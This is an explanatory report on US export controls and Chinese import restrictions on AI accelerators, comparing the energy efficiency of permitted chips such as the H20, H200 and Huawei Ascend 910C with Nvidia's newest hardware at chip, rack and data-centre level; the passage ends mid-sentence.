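# How restrictions on AI chips affect energy efficiency and algorithmic progress

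## What do the restrictions forbid, and which chips remain available?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to apply for a licence. China uses import restrictions, meaning rules or official pressure, to keep many foreign chips out so that Chinese chipmakers find customers. Together, the two governments determine what hardware a Chinese AI company can use. That hardware affects how much electricity the company needs for a given piece of work, and possibly how hard its engineers look for methods that need less computation.

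### What the chips do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time. The dominant accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which were developed from chips for video games. In 2017 Nvidia adapted them by adding units called Tensor Cores, each of which could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). That amounts to 64 multiplications, each with an addition.

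Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in operations, and AI developers use it for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, often on thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes little compute, but inference as a whole may take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, according to the think tank Institute for Progress in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

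The three main ingredients of a finished accelerator are a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one holds up the whole chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Its quality depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, which is labelled in nanometres (nm). Newer nodes have smaller numbers, pack more transistors into each square millimetre and generally need less electricity per operation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has almost 90% of the world's capacity for leading-edge chips. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. If the memory is too slow, the processor sits idle. This problem is growing even without trade restrictions. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years,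 but their memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory into one product.

A chip's power is the rate at which it draws electricity, measured in watts. Its energy use is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A chip with a lower power rating can still be less energy-efficient, meaning it does less useful work per unit of electricity. For example, a chip that draws 1,000 watts and finishes a job in one hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour, while a chip that draws 400 watts but takes five hours to do the same job uses 2 kilowatt-hours.

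### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls. The first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted chips that met two conditions. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800. The agency adopted a presumption of denial for most applications to sell these chips to China. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment to keep China from making the chips itself.

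The restrictions covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by designing chips that met just one. It launched the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips, and kept selling to China.

The multiplication by bit length needs a word of explanation. A chip can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and it handles the short ones faster. Multiplying speed by length puts both on one scale: 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both come to 4,800. Later rules named the measure total processing performance (TPP):

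TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication with one addition, hence the 2. Where a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024, has a TPP more than eight times the threshold. Its advertised peak is 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros when half the numbers are zero. The agency does not count the speedup from sparsity. Without it, the peak is about 10,000 trillion operations per second, or 5,000 trillion multiply-accumulates, so the TPP is 2 × 5,000 × 4 = 40,000.

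In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the test in a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. Chips with slower links were no longer exempt, so the A800 and H800 fell under the ban. The agency explained, in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new test added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have sold many small chips, each under the TPP limit, that together did the work of a large one.

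| Control class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and falls outside both classes. With the same TPP on 300 square millimetres, the density is 6.7, which puts the chip in the upper class. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400.

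The 2023 rule also covered many more countries and applied to Chinese companies abroad. A seller needs a licence to ship the chips to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm's data centre is. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that this requirement was still in force in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

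In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and revised the limits on chipmaking tools. It restricts HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this seems to leave the eight-year-old HBM2 standard unrestricted and to restrict everything newer. The memory control applies only to HBM sold separately. When HBM is already in the same package as a processor, the limits on the processor apply instead.

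In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which was meant to create a worldwide licensing system. It placed countries in tiers and controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. This changed little for Chinese buyers, because the framework had kept the 2023 thresholds for TPP and density.

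US policy on individual chips changed more abruptly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales, but in July the government promised to grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip from 2024, on condition that the government collect 25% of the proceeds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The agency now judges applications to export chips to users in China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. For each chip,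 the total processing performance that a seller exports to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. The Institute for Progress estimates that this cap would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence for chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 300 B200s) in total to companies with headquarters in China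 or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned users there, and formally rescinds most of the diffusion framework.

None of these thresholds concerns energy efficiency, so a chip that used half or twice as much electricity for the same work would be treated the same. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to report a chip's peak power consumption but does not limit it. The density test may even work against efficiency, because a chip passes more easily if it is made on an older process node, with fewer transistors per square millimetre.

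### How far behind the permitted chips are

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the MIT research group FutureTech compared the 2025 B300, the fastest Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, with the fastest chip that Nvidia could export to a restricted country. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip allowed under the 2025 thresholds. After the US government allowed exports of the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54. The B300's advantage was smaller per dollar of purchase price, at 5.16 times the H20 and 2.57 times the H200.

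The study also gives 3.54 for the original 2022 rule, because that rule allowed the H800, which has the same generation of processor as the H200 and runs AI arithmetic at full speed.

These ratios compare peak figures from specifications, not performance on real workloads or electricity use. A chip with 23.6 times the speed may also draw more power. The ratios also assume that the controls work and that no other supplier offers a comparable chip, and they can change over time. Nvidia has already moved production to its next generation, Vera Rubin, while the ceiling for exports to China remains at a TPP of 21,000. If chips keep improving at their past pace, the 3.54 ratio will roughly double every year and a half until Washington raises the ceiling.

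### China's own limits

Chinese authorities can keep out chips that the United States has licensed for export. In 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. They also resisted the H200. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Nvidia halted production in early March after making about 250,000 new units. According to the Institute for Progress, it stopped because it was still waiting for Beijing to approve imports.

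By July Beijing was preparing to let in limited numbers of H200s. Analysts saw this as temporary relief for a bottleneck in training, with self-sufficiency still the goal (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). That month Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Deliveries began in August under import licences that China grants case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, though Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. These numbers are approximate, since they come from a *Financial Times* report with two unnamed sources, relayed by Reuters (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach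 China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Still, they suggest that in the summer of 2026 Beijing was limiting the number of H200s on the mainland more tightly than Washington was.

The two governments also differ on where Chinese companies may use the chips. Beijing wants the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so that domestic chipmakers keep the home market. Washington considers who owns the chips as well as where they are. It reviews exports to users in China and Macau case by case, but a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Europe, for example, still faces a presumption of denial. Shipments to Hong Kong can meet both sets of rules. American export law treats it as part of China, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border, and Chinese regulators have told companies that they may ship the processors there.

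### What a restricted buyer can use

Leaving smuggling aside, a Chinese developer has four sources of compute.

**Older generations.** The controls cover none of the data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released before 2019, but most of those released from 2020 onwards. Chinese companies also own restricted chips that they bought before the rules tightened. The H200 is now one generation behind Nvidia's current products and is the fastest Nvidia chip that a Chinese company can hope to import.

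Nvidia makes cut-down export models to fit the rules, and what it removes depends on the rule. For the A800 and H800, it reduced the speed at which chips exchange data, which matters most when a developer spreads training over many chips. For the H20, it reduced arithmetic speed instead. By the FutureTech ratios, the H200 has between six and seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Two smaller models, the L2 and L20, also stay within the limits.

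**Domestic chips.** The best-known Chinese AI chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only marginally more powerful. Supply is limited because Huawei has no access to the most advanced manufacturing. The researchers put the production capacity of Chinese makers such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expect it to fall to 2.2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that one million H200s would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which implies a domestic output equal to about 250,000 H200s. James reports that Chinese chips nevertheless face little competition within China.

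A Chinese company can **rent compute abroad** by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in another country and paying by the hour. Of the four sources, only this one gives it the newest chips, with their full energy efficiency, and the electricity comes from the host country's grid. Until November 2026, the main American controls applied to shipping chips and left much of this trade open. The American government now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, though Morrison Foerster calls its assertions contestable. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Chinese developers who lose that access will have to use the slower chips they can run at home.

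## Why do older and less advanced chips use more electricity for the same work?

The chips that Chinese companies can import or make in China mostly do less arithmetic per joule than the best American ones. Many also spend more time waiting for data, and some need more supporting equipment. These disadvantages multiply, so a few modest ones can cause a large difference in electricity use.

### The energy of a task

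Suppose a task needs N operations. A chip with a peak speed of R operations per second would finish it in N/R seconds if it never had to wait. Real workloads reach only a share of the peak, the utilisation u, so the job takes N/(R × u) seconds. A chip with a power rating of P watts that draws, on average, a share c of its rating therefore uses N × c × P/(R × u) joules. If e stands for R/P, the peak number of operations per joule, then adding two overheads gives:

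E = N / (e × u) × c × h × PUE

The overhead h is the electricity use of a whole server and its network connections, divided by that of the accelerators alone. It covers the fans, the networking and the host processors that organise the work. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity use of the whole data centre divided by that of its computing equipment. It covers cooling and losses in the power supply.

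The factor c corrects for idle power, because a waiting chip still draws power, though less than a busy one. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, analysed measurements from servers with eight H100s each. One server drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test, against a manufacturer's rating of 10.2. Two training runs of an image-recognition model on that server show how waiting increases energy use. When the chips received 512 images at a time, frequent memory transfers held them up, and the server drew 4.6 kilowatts for 27 hours, using 123 kilowatt-hours. When they received 4,096 at a time, the server drew 5.8 kilowatts but finished in about 5 hours, using 30 kilowatt-hours.

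This worked example compares a training job of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists their peak 16-bit speeds as 2,250 and 752 trillion operations per second and their power ratings as 1,000 and 700 watts, which together determine e. The value of 1.5 for h is a rough estimate from the H100 server, which drew 8.4 kilowatts under stress and has eight accelerators with a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts. The other values are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

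| | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| e, trillion operations per joule | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| u, utilisation | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| c, share of rated power drawn | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| h, server and network overhead | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| E, kilowatt-hours | 500,000 | 1.3 million |

For the B200, 10²⁴ divided by (2.25 × 10¹² × 0.40) is 1.11 × 10¹² joules. Multiplying by 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 gives 1.8 × 10¹² joules, or 500,000 kilowatt-hours. The Ascend needs a little over 2.6 times as much. This ratio is the energy penalty, meaning the electricity a restricted buyer's hardware needs for a task divided by what the best available hardware needs. It combines a factor of 2.1 from peak efficiency and a factor of about 1.26 from the assumptions about utilisation and networking.

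### Transistors, number formats and instructions

Chips made on newer process nodes use less electricity for the same work because their transistors are smaller and the wires between them are shorter, so less electric charge moves each time a transistor switches.

China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot make transistors as small as TSMC's. Its most advanced process in mass production, a 7-nanometre-class one called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. The main cause is the US restriction on advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030. SMIC's next step should increase density by only about 20%, while TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class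 process for 2028, so TSMC's roughly twofold lead in density will probably persist.

Twice the density does not mean half the energy. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has argued that smaller transistors contributed rather little to past gains. In slides for a workshop, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, broke down the increase in the speed of a single Nvidia chip between 2012 and 2024:

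| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 to 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 to 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |
| Larger dies | 2 |

With the higher values, the factors multiply to 4,800, close to the 5,000-fold gain Dally reports. The newer chip also draws about four times as much power, so operations per joule rose only 1,250-fold.

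Number formats matter so much because short numbers need far simpler circuits. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, an earlier talk by Dally (2023), reports that on an old 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2. Complex instructions also save energy. Fetching and decoding an instruction, along with its data, took about 30 picojoules, twenty times as much as the single multiply-and-add that followed. An instruction that multiplies whole grids of numbers spreads this overhead over many operations, reducing it to about 20%.

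The breakdown makes progress look faster than it was, because a 4-bit operation does not do the same work as a 32-bit one. For this reason, Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise calculations that mix number formats. One popular calculation of this kind implies that chip speed grew 138% a year, but using 16-bit numbers throughout, they find growth of at most 73% a year, even when they count sparsity.

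Still, Nvidia's recent chips support Dally's main point. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 and the later B100 at 700 watts each, made with closely related TSMC processes, 4N and 4NP. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B100 about 1,800 trillion. Nvidia thus raised peak efficiency by about 80% with hardly any help from smaller transistors.

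A chipmaker without access to newer manufacturing processes can still make many of these improvements. Number formats and instructions are part of a chip's design, so Huawei can build them into chips made on SMIC's existing production lines. The Ascend 910C handles 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers but has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, argues that 8-bit integers can be about as efficient as 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 950, which went into mass production in 2026, adds both 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

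Dally also called number formats and complex instructions "largely mined out", according to the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), a record of the same workshop. If that is right, Nvidia has little left to gain from the two methods that helped it most, and Huawei can catch up on them. Huawei's older manufacturing process would still be a disadvantage. By Dally's figures, however, moving from 28 to 4 nanometres cut the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of only about three, so being one or two generations behind should raise it by a smaller factor.

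Huawei hopes to get round the density limit by stacking layers of logic. It reports that the first phone chip made this way uses 41% less power. But Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend chip before 2030, and thinks that even then it would be less power-efficient than a flat chip of equivalent density.

### Moving data

Arithmetic often uses less energy than fetching the data. In Dally's figures for the 45-nanometre era, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the chip took 5 picojoules. Reading it from a separate memory chip took 640, over 170 times the energy needed to multiply two such numbers.

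Moving data still takes much more energy than arithmetic on modern hardware. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured about 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation on an H100 that had plenty of arithmetic to do on each piece of data. A recent type of HBM uses 3.44 picojoules per bit, so fetching a single 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 55 operations. A chip is therefore efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it. When Adiletta and colleagues ran small jobs with little reuse on the H100, the energy per operation rose 10- to 1,000-fold.

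Short number formats help here too, because they leave fewer bits to move. For a model with 70 billion parameters on H100s, *The 1/W Law* (2026) calculates that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the time the chips need to read the model's weights, from 6.7 to 3.4 milliseconds.

Huawei's chips are particularly weak in memory. China's own HBM is about two generations behind the best, and the 910C relied on foreign HBM, much of it stockpiled before the United States restricted memory exports in December 2024. The 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950, probably has no HBM. It reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, half as much as the 910C and a fifth as much as the B200. A second version, the 950DT, should reach 4 terabytes per second, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only about 320,000 in 2026. In the formula, slow memory lowers u faster than it lowers c.

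### Joining many weak chips

A large model needs many chips that work together and constantly exchange results. It takes about 215 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match the peak 16-bit performance of the 72 chips in one Nvidia NVL72 rack. Huawei has responded by building very large systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 chips across 16 racks.

Nvidia can use copper cables inside its rack, but Huawei uses optical links to cover the longer distances between racks. A module at each end of an optical link converts electrical signals into light or back again, which takes power however short the link is. According to Epoch AI, larger systems of this kind also need more switches and ports, take up more floor space and break down more often. The extra switches and ports add to the system's electricity use.

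Huawei's manufacturing problems increase electricity use further. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 contains two of about 400. Epoch AI attributes the smaller size to defects, which are more likely in large dies and make them expensive to produce on a less mature process. Smaller dies hold fewer arithmetic units, so the same work needs more chips and more links between them.

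Utilisation may also fall. Huawei's next system connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to communicate at full speed at once. Messages between distant chips pass through several shared links, so chips have to wait for data unless the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

Optical links can save energy. At the workshop, Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, which develops them, said that a wire's energy use grows with its length while an optical link's does not. His company found a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency in experiments with optics built in right beside the processors, according to the National Academies. Popovic expected the manufacturing base for this to take another two to three years to develop.

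### Software that leaves chips idle

Software controls how the work is divided among chips, when they fetch data and how much arithmetic they can do while they wait. The same hardware can run much faster with different software. Epoch AI cites a test of a recent Nvidia rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

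Nvidia has developed its software platform, CUDA, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about twelve years younger, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe it as unstable and badly documented. Huawei's Ascend chips are also harder to program. In *Ascend to Science*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted five scientific applications to these chips and found that they had to control explicitly where each step ran and how data moved between the chip's internal memories. Line-by-line translation of code written for Nvidia chips was often not enough.

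*MindVL* (2025), which describes a model that handles both images and text, reports similar trouble with the older Ascend 910B. The chip had slower memory than Nvidia's, and its cards could exchange only 64 gigabytes per second. The developers compensated with better scheduling and with fused operators, which combine several steps so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back.

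It is hard to say how much all this lowers utilisation. In tests of large matrix multiplications, the H100 reached 70–75% of its peak. Blablová and Rahman estimate about 80% for the 910C, which would put Huawei ahead. They start from a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the 910C delivers about 60% of the H100's performance, and they take this to mean 60% of the H100's theoretical peak. It seems more likely that DeepSeek was comparing real speeds, in which case the 910C reached only 56–60% of its own peak. Training a large model over thousands of chips is also much harder than multiplying matrices, and DeepSeek reportedly gave up an attempt to do so on Ascend chips.

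Developers can improve poor software for chips that are already installed, but they can't fix a gap in lithography that way. Epoch AI suggests that CANN could catch up because Chinese developers who must use Ascend chips will find its faults and help fix them. The Ascend 950 also supports the programming style that CUDA is based on.

### What a time lag costs

There is a shortcut for estimating the penalty without examining each cause. Suppose the efficiency of the best chip doubles every T years. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). A buyer whose chips lag L years behind has only reached 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the penalty:

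penalty = 2^(L/T)

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.57 years for the fastest Nvidia chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. At Nvidia's rate of improvement, a chip three years behind would take 3.8 times as much electricity for the same work, and a chip four years behind would take 5.8 times as much.

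This range of roughly four to six is probably too high for 16-bit work today. The doubling time behind it covers 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia first added circuits for 16-bit numbers and then Tensor Cores, and neither step can be repeated. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, peak efficiency rose from 0.42 trillion operations per joule for the V100 of 2017 to 2.25 trillion for the B200 of 2024. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 2.9 years, and the same lag raises electricity use by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.6. The direct comparison in the worked example also gave 2.1 for peak efficiency. An imported H200, which has the same arithmetic speed and power rating as the H100, would use 1.6 times as much electricity as the B200 for the same work at peak efficiency.

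The penalty could rise again for two reasons. First, the B200 supports shorter number formats than the 910C. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 performs about 10 trillion operations per joule. The 910C's shortest format is 8-bit, and if it runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, as is usual, it performs 2.1 trillion per joule. The penalty would therefore be 4.7 for a model that works well with 4-bit numbers. Second, Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the B200's generation, far more than either doubling time would predict for two years. Manufacturers tend to choose favourable workloads for such claims, but if this one is even approximately right, the penalty will rise sharply as Rubin chips replace older ones.

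These are all peak figures based on power ratings, so they leave out utilisation and overheads, which tend to increase the penalty. A later section covers measurements of real systems. The figures also cover only arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per watt doubled only every 3.92 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so a chip three to four years behind uses 1.7 to 2.0 times as much electricity for work limited by memory.

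### Why the answer depends on the workload

Either arithmetic or memory can limit a program's speed, depending on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. On a chip with peak speed R and memory bandwidth B, a program with intensity I can run no faster than the smaller of R and B × I. The two limits are equal when I = R/B. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) calculates this value for the H100 as 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 295 operations per byte. A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while a program with a higher intensity is compute-bound.

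Training is mostly compute-bound because the chip processes many pieces of text together and reuses each weight many times. The same is true of prefill, the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the whole prompt at once. The next stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each one. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a single request involves one operation per byte. Serving 32 requests together raises this to about 32, still far below 295.

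The H20 comes from the same generation as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Tom's Hardware lists it at 400 watts, with a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's. The table compares it with other chips, using peak speeds and power ratings from the sources above.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Gigabytes read per joule | Operations per byte where the limits meet |
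|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.78 | 5.1 | 153 |
| H20 | 0.37 | 10.0 | 37 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.07 | 4.6 | 235 |
| H100 | 1.41 | 4.8 | 295 |
| H200 | 1.41 | 6.9 | 206 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 8.0 | 281 |

The H20 is the least energy-efficient chip in the table for compute-bound work. It takes 6.7 times as long as an H100 to do the same training job and draws 57% of the power, so it uses 3.8 times as much electricity. It uses 6 times as much as a B200. The H20 is inefficient because a rule limits its arithmetic speed, not because its transistors are old.

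The H20 is faster than the H100 for memory-bound work. With 32 requests at a time, the H100 can perform at most 3.35 × 32 = 107 trillion operations per second, and the H20 at most 128 trillion, which is 19% more. This fits an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the H20 is over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *The H20 Problem*, in which the Institute for Progress called for a halt to H20 exports, cites that estimate. The lead does not hold for every kind of text generation, because above 37 requests at a time the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit, while the H100 can still speed up.

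The power ratings also overstate how much electricity the H20 saves during decode, because an H100 can run far below its rating. In the test by Adiletta and colleagues, an H100 drew 90% of its rated power during prefill but only 34%, about 240 watts, during decode.

The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but better memory, so it is further evidence that memory alone can change efficiency. In a memory-bound test, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that an H200 capped at 400 watts was more efficient than an H100 at its full 700 watts. For text generation with a 70-billion-parameter model, *The 1/W Law* projects that the H200 produces 2.1 times as many tokens per unit of electricity as the H100. Part of this gain comes from faster memory, and the rest comes from larger memory, which lets the chip serve 44 requests at once instead of 22. The same paper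 projects that the B200 produces only 1.3 times as many tokens per unit of electricity as the H200. A Chinese company that obtains H200s would therefore lose less efficiency in generating text than in training.

Companies can reduce the penalty further by giving each chip the work that suits it. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that splits a model between two types of Nvidia chip. H20s handle attention, the step that rereads the earlier text and depends on bandwidth, while L40S chips, which offer more arithmetic speed per dollar, handle the rest. Huawei has designed two versions of the Ascend 950 to divide work in the same way. The one with slow memory is meant for prefill, where bandwidth matters less, and the one with scarce HBM is meant for decode.

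## How large is the energy penalty in real systems?

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, for the same peak computing performance. Estimates for racks and whole data centres agree on this, partly because they start from the same specifications. Estimates for actual workloads vary more, from 1.3 times as much electricity as an H20 for generating text to about seven times as much as a B300 for training. These estimates come from specifications, satellite images, company disclosures and models, not from metered electricity use.

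### Rack against rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built from 910Cs, competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of B200s. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the two systems' peak performance relative to their estimated total power, including the network.

| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to NVL72 | Power per unit relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
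| Total power | 4.1 times | |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times | 1.2 times |

The last column is roughly 4.1 divided by the column before it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reported slightly lower ratios from SemiAnalysis (2.3, 1.8 and 1.1), so the firm seems to have revised its power estimate since then.

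The power ratings of the chips alone gave a penalty of 2.1 for 16-bit arithmetic, so the rest of the system raises the penalty by about a fifth. Much of that increase probably comes from the network, since the CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical modules and fills four of its 16 racks with switches.

The penalty should be near 2.5 for training, which is mostly compute-bound, and closer to 1.9 for text generation, which is mostly memory-bound. Huawei is almost level on memory capacity, which matters when it determines how many requests a system can serve at once.

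### Data centre against data centre

Epoch AI estimates the electricity needs of large AI data centres and their computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak output of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling. Its *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power.

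- Horinger: 170,000 kilowatts / 81,000 = 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent
- Colossus 2: 946,000 kilowatts / 1,112,000 = 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent
- Penalty: 2.1 / 0.85 = 2.5

The figures for Colossus 2 are more reliable because they come from a filing by its owner, SpaceX. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power", 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. (GB200s and GB300s are B200s and B300s sold together with Nvidia's own host processors.) These add up to about 830 MW, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives the 946 MW.

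Huawei has published nothing comparable about Horinger, so Epoch AI worked from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe how they did it. AI servers give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can see it. From the type, size and number of cooling units, the researchers estimated how much heat each building can get rid of. They then applied a formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

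IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One of the campus's three zones has few cooling towers, so the researchers assumed it holds no powerful AI chips and excluded it. That left four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW.

The cooling equipment sets a ceiling of 286 MW, but Epoch AI estimates that the installed computers can draw only 170 MW, after two deductions. First, it assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus. That leaves about 217 MW. Second, it subtracts 46 MW for one of the four buildings, which showed no signs of operation and which it expects to start up in December 2026. Images of the other buildings showed what looked like vapour above a cooling tower, or the coloured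 ghost images of fan blades that appear when a fan is turning.

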